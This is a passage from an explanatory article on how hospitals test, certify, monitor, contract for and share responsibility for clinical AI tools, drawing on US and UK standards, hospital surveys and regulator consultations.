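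In England, an older safety standard called DCB0160 requires any NHS organization that deploys health software to identify the hazards of using it there, keep a log of them and have a qualified clinician approve the safety case. The assessment is local, so it should catch problems such as a slow network or a missing fallback plan. But an organization can write a thorough hazard log without measuring the model's accuracy. Adding a local accuracy test to this process might be easier than creating a new process.

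### Certificates for hospitals

In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, introduced a voluntary certification for the use of AI. It had published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In it, the two organizations asked hospitals to set up oversight, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality and report safety problems confidentially.

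The Joint Commission's certification covers the hospital, not the products it uses. This is sensible, because certifying a sepsis model could not guarantee that it works everywhere. But a hospital that has satisfied the Joint Commission about how it manages AI could still be running a model that performs badly on its patients. Patients, insurers and anyone else relying on the certificate should therefore ask for the tool's latest local results.

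The American College of Radiology's practice parameter describes how radiologists should choose, test and monitor AI. The college calls its practice parameters educational guides, not legal standards of care, though a court might consider one when judging whether a radiology department acted reasonably. In December 2026 the college also announced an accreditation program, which will start with ten pilot sites in 2027.

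Radiology is a good place to try AI accreditation, because departments already let outsiders inspect their scanners and the American College of Radiology already runs a monitoring registry, Assess-AI. A pilot could test whether small departments can meet the requirements, which a trial at ten large academic centers would not show.

### Reporting errors

US hospitals must tell the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury, and must also report deaths to the FDA. This system works best for visible failures, such as a pump that stops. If a model and the radiologist both miss a cancer, nobody has anything to report until the patient becomes ill, and perhaps not even then.

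The forms also don't suit AI. The American Hospital Association points out that they have categories for malfunction, injury and death, but none for AI-specific risks. It suggests recording how stable the algorithm is and whether local patients have come to differ from those in the training data. Only a hospital that already monitors the model could fill in these fields, so better forms would mostly help hospitals that have data staff.

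ECRI, a nonprofit organization that investigates the safety of medical technology, runs a network through which hospitals can share reports of AI errors. Reports from many hospitals can reveal a pattern that a single hospital would mistake for bad luck. For example, three hospitals might each find that an AI note-writing tool recorded an examination that never happened after the same software update. But hospitals can't calculate an error rate from these reports, because nobody knows how many times staff used the tool or how many errors they overlooked. If one product has ten reports and another has two, the first may just be more widely used.

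ECRI also has a contract with the FDA to evaluate AI devices in use. These evaluations could supply the missing rates if ECRI examined ordinary cases as well as reported failures. Another advantage is that ECRI doesn't sell the products. The evaluations would be most useful to other hospitals if ECRI published results by site and scanner.

### How many hospitals test

The best-known national figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospital information technology. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the responses and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.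 About 40% of all US hospitals had therefore evaluated accuracy locally, and about 25% were using models without reporting that they had done so.

The figures were higher in the next year's survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a 2025 data brief from the US health department, reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024 and 74% evaluated it for bias. The rise may be partly real and partly due to differences in how the two analyses counted evaluations.

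Both sets of figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models, because hospitals reported the figures themselves and "evaluated" could mean anything from a test on 12,000 patients with a pass mark fixed in advance to a quick look at a chart from the maker. The surveys also covered predictive models in patient records, so they provide little evidence about AI that reads images or writes notes.

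In the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins, those in larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test locally. So the hospitals that skip testing are often the ones whose patients and equipment least resemble those of the academic centers where researchers study the models. The American Hospital Association says many rural and other under-resourced hospitals have not adopted AI tools because they lack the staff to oversee them. A strict rule that every hospital must test could protect patients at hospitals that now skip testing, but unless under-resourced hospitals get help, it could also keep useful tools from their patients.

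### Getting help without hiring data scientists

Joining a shared registry takes the least work for a small hospital, and one such registry, Assess-AI, costs much less than a data scientist's salary. But a registry only collects data once the tool is in use, so it can't replace testing beforehand. Assess-AI also covers only imaging, and someone at the hospital still has to look into the disagreements it finds.

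A regional testing service could do more, with a university hospital or state hospital association employing the statisticians and running the same tests for many small hospitals. One precedent is the 62 regional centers that the US government funded, starting in 2010, to help small practices and rural hospitals install electronic records.

Pooling patients across hospitals also eases the shortage of cases, but it can hide a failure at one hospital. Suppose ten small hospitals each have 25 patients with sepsis, and a model's sensitivity is 80% at nine of them and 40% at the tenth. The pooled estimate is 76%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the model appears to work well. The tenth hospital's own estimate is 40%, with a margin of about 19 points, so even the upper end of its range, 59%, is far below 80%. The service should therefore report each hospital's own estimate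 alongside the pooled one.

One drawback of regional services is that they need legal agreements to handle patients' records. Another is that a visiting statistician may not know that a hospital's laboratory has changed its test kit. Hospitals can reduce this risk by naming a local nurse or doctor to answer questions about how staff record information. A service that depends on manufacturers for its income could also come under pressure to pass their products. Paying for the service through a shared hospital fund can reduce that pressure.

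The maker can run the test itself. It has the engineers, knows the model's inputs and may have seen the same fault elsewhere. Kheiron did this kind of work for Mia in Grampian. But the maker is then judging its own product, and a convenient choice of label, such as Epic's billing codes for sepsis, can make a model look better than it is even if nobody cheats.

A hospital with no statistician can still keep control of a test run by the model's maker if it chooses the months of data, defines what counts as a case and sets the pass mark before the maker sees any results. A clinician should then check perhaps 50 of the labels by hand, including some for patients the model didn't flag. This work takes days and guards against the most likely ways the result could mislead.

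### Putting evidence into the contract

A hospital has the most influence over a tool's maker just before it signs the contract. Once staff depend on the tool, replacing it is expensive, and the maker has less reason to investigate complaints. Besides the update notices and access to old versions needed for a safe rollback, the contract could include these terms.

| Term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
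| The hospital may leave without paying if the model fails an agreed local test | Keeping a poor model because the money is already gone |
| The hospital owns its copy of the inputs, scores and versions | Being unable to monitor the model or compare it with a rival |
| The maker reports serious failures at other customers' sites | Finding out about a known scanner problem from a harmed patient |
| The maker helps to retest after the hospital changes equipment, at a stated price | A dispute over who pays when an upgrade shifts the scores |
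| The maker gives notice when its own supplier changes the language model | A tool that changes without anyone at the hospital knowing |

The last term may be hard for the maker to keep. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how device makers can detect and respond to updates to models that other companies supply, for instance through contracts or technical controls. If the maker has no such agreement with its supplier, the hospital can't rely much on its promise. The hospital should ask the maker to show how it would find out about an update.

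A 25-bed hospital can't dictate terms to a large software company. It could buy jointly with other hospitals, or adopt the contract of a larger hospital system nearby. If the company refuses every change, the hospital can at least choose a short first contract and schedule its own test before renewal.

### Who should pay, and who should answer for it

Hospitals and makers disagree sharply about who should monitor AI devices. The FDA received more than 100 comments when it asked how to measure the devices' performance in real use, according to MedTech Dive. Hospitals and medical groups said that monitoring was the makers' job. The American Hospital Association argues that makers sell the tools and that hospitals often can't see inside them well enough to find a fault. It wants standards that specify what makers should measure, what result should prompt a closer look and what makers must tell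 customers. The American College of Surgeons also said that vendors should be responsible, not surgeons.

Device makers replied that existing quality rules cover monitoring and that no single method suits every device. AdvaMed warned that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, might not need monitoring after sale.

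The evidence is against the last suggestion. Mia did not change in Grampian, but the scanner upgrade still disrupted its results. A locked model needs monitoring because it can't adapt to a new scanner, laboratory kit or group of patients. AdvaMed's point that one method won't suit every device is better supported. A fracture detector and a sepsis alert, for example, need different checks.

The hospitals' argument is also incomplete. Only the hospital can see that a ward has started ordering a blood test less often, that a data feed fails at night or that nurses no longer answer the alerts, and it causes some of these problems itself. If makers were responsible for everything, they might reasonably insist on controlling the hospital's equipment and staffing, or refuse to sell to hospitals with unusual patients.

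It makes more sense to give each duty to whoever can prevent the failure. The maker should be responsible for the model, its updates, the claims made about it and the software needed to test it locally. The hospital should be responsible for its data feed, the changes it makes to equipment, the response to alerts and the decision to keep using the tool. For faults that arise from the combination of the model and the hospital's data or equipment, as in Grampian, a contract should specify who investigates first and who pays.

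Patients who wrote to the FDA raised other concerns, which neither side's proposals fully address. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, said that a faulty device can lead to extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why a care plan changed. These effects rarely appear in performance reports. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked that patients be told when AI has influenced their care and when the model has changed. A hospital could act on both concerns now by telling patients which AI tools it uses and asking a sample of patients who had false alerts what happened next.

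Hospitals and patients will eventually bear the cost of testing, no matter who pays first. The American Hospital Association says that makers often pass on their FDA application fees through higher prices. But building each test once can reduce the total work. If 100 hospitals each spend 200 hours designing and running a test of the same product, they use 20,000 hours. If the maker or a shared service spends 400 hours building the test once, and each hospital spends 20 hours checking labels and reading the results, the total is 2,400 hours. This is a good reason to have makers build the testing software and include it in the price.

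Even 20 hours may be too many for a hospital with no spare staff, and charging every customer the same amount would burden the smallest hospitals most. The American Hospital Association asks federal agencies to work together on training, technical help and possibly grants for such hospitals. Public money would be easier to justify if the results had to be shared with other hospitals, because another small hospital with the same scanner could then start from those results.
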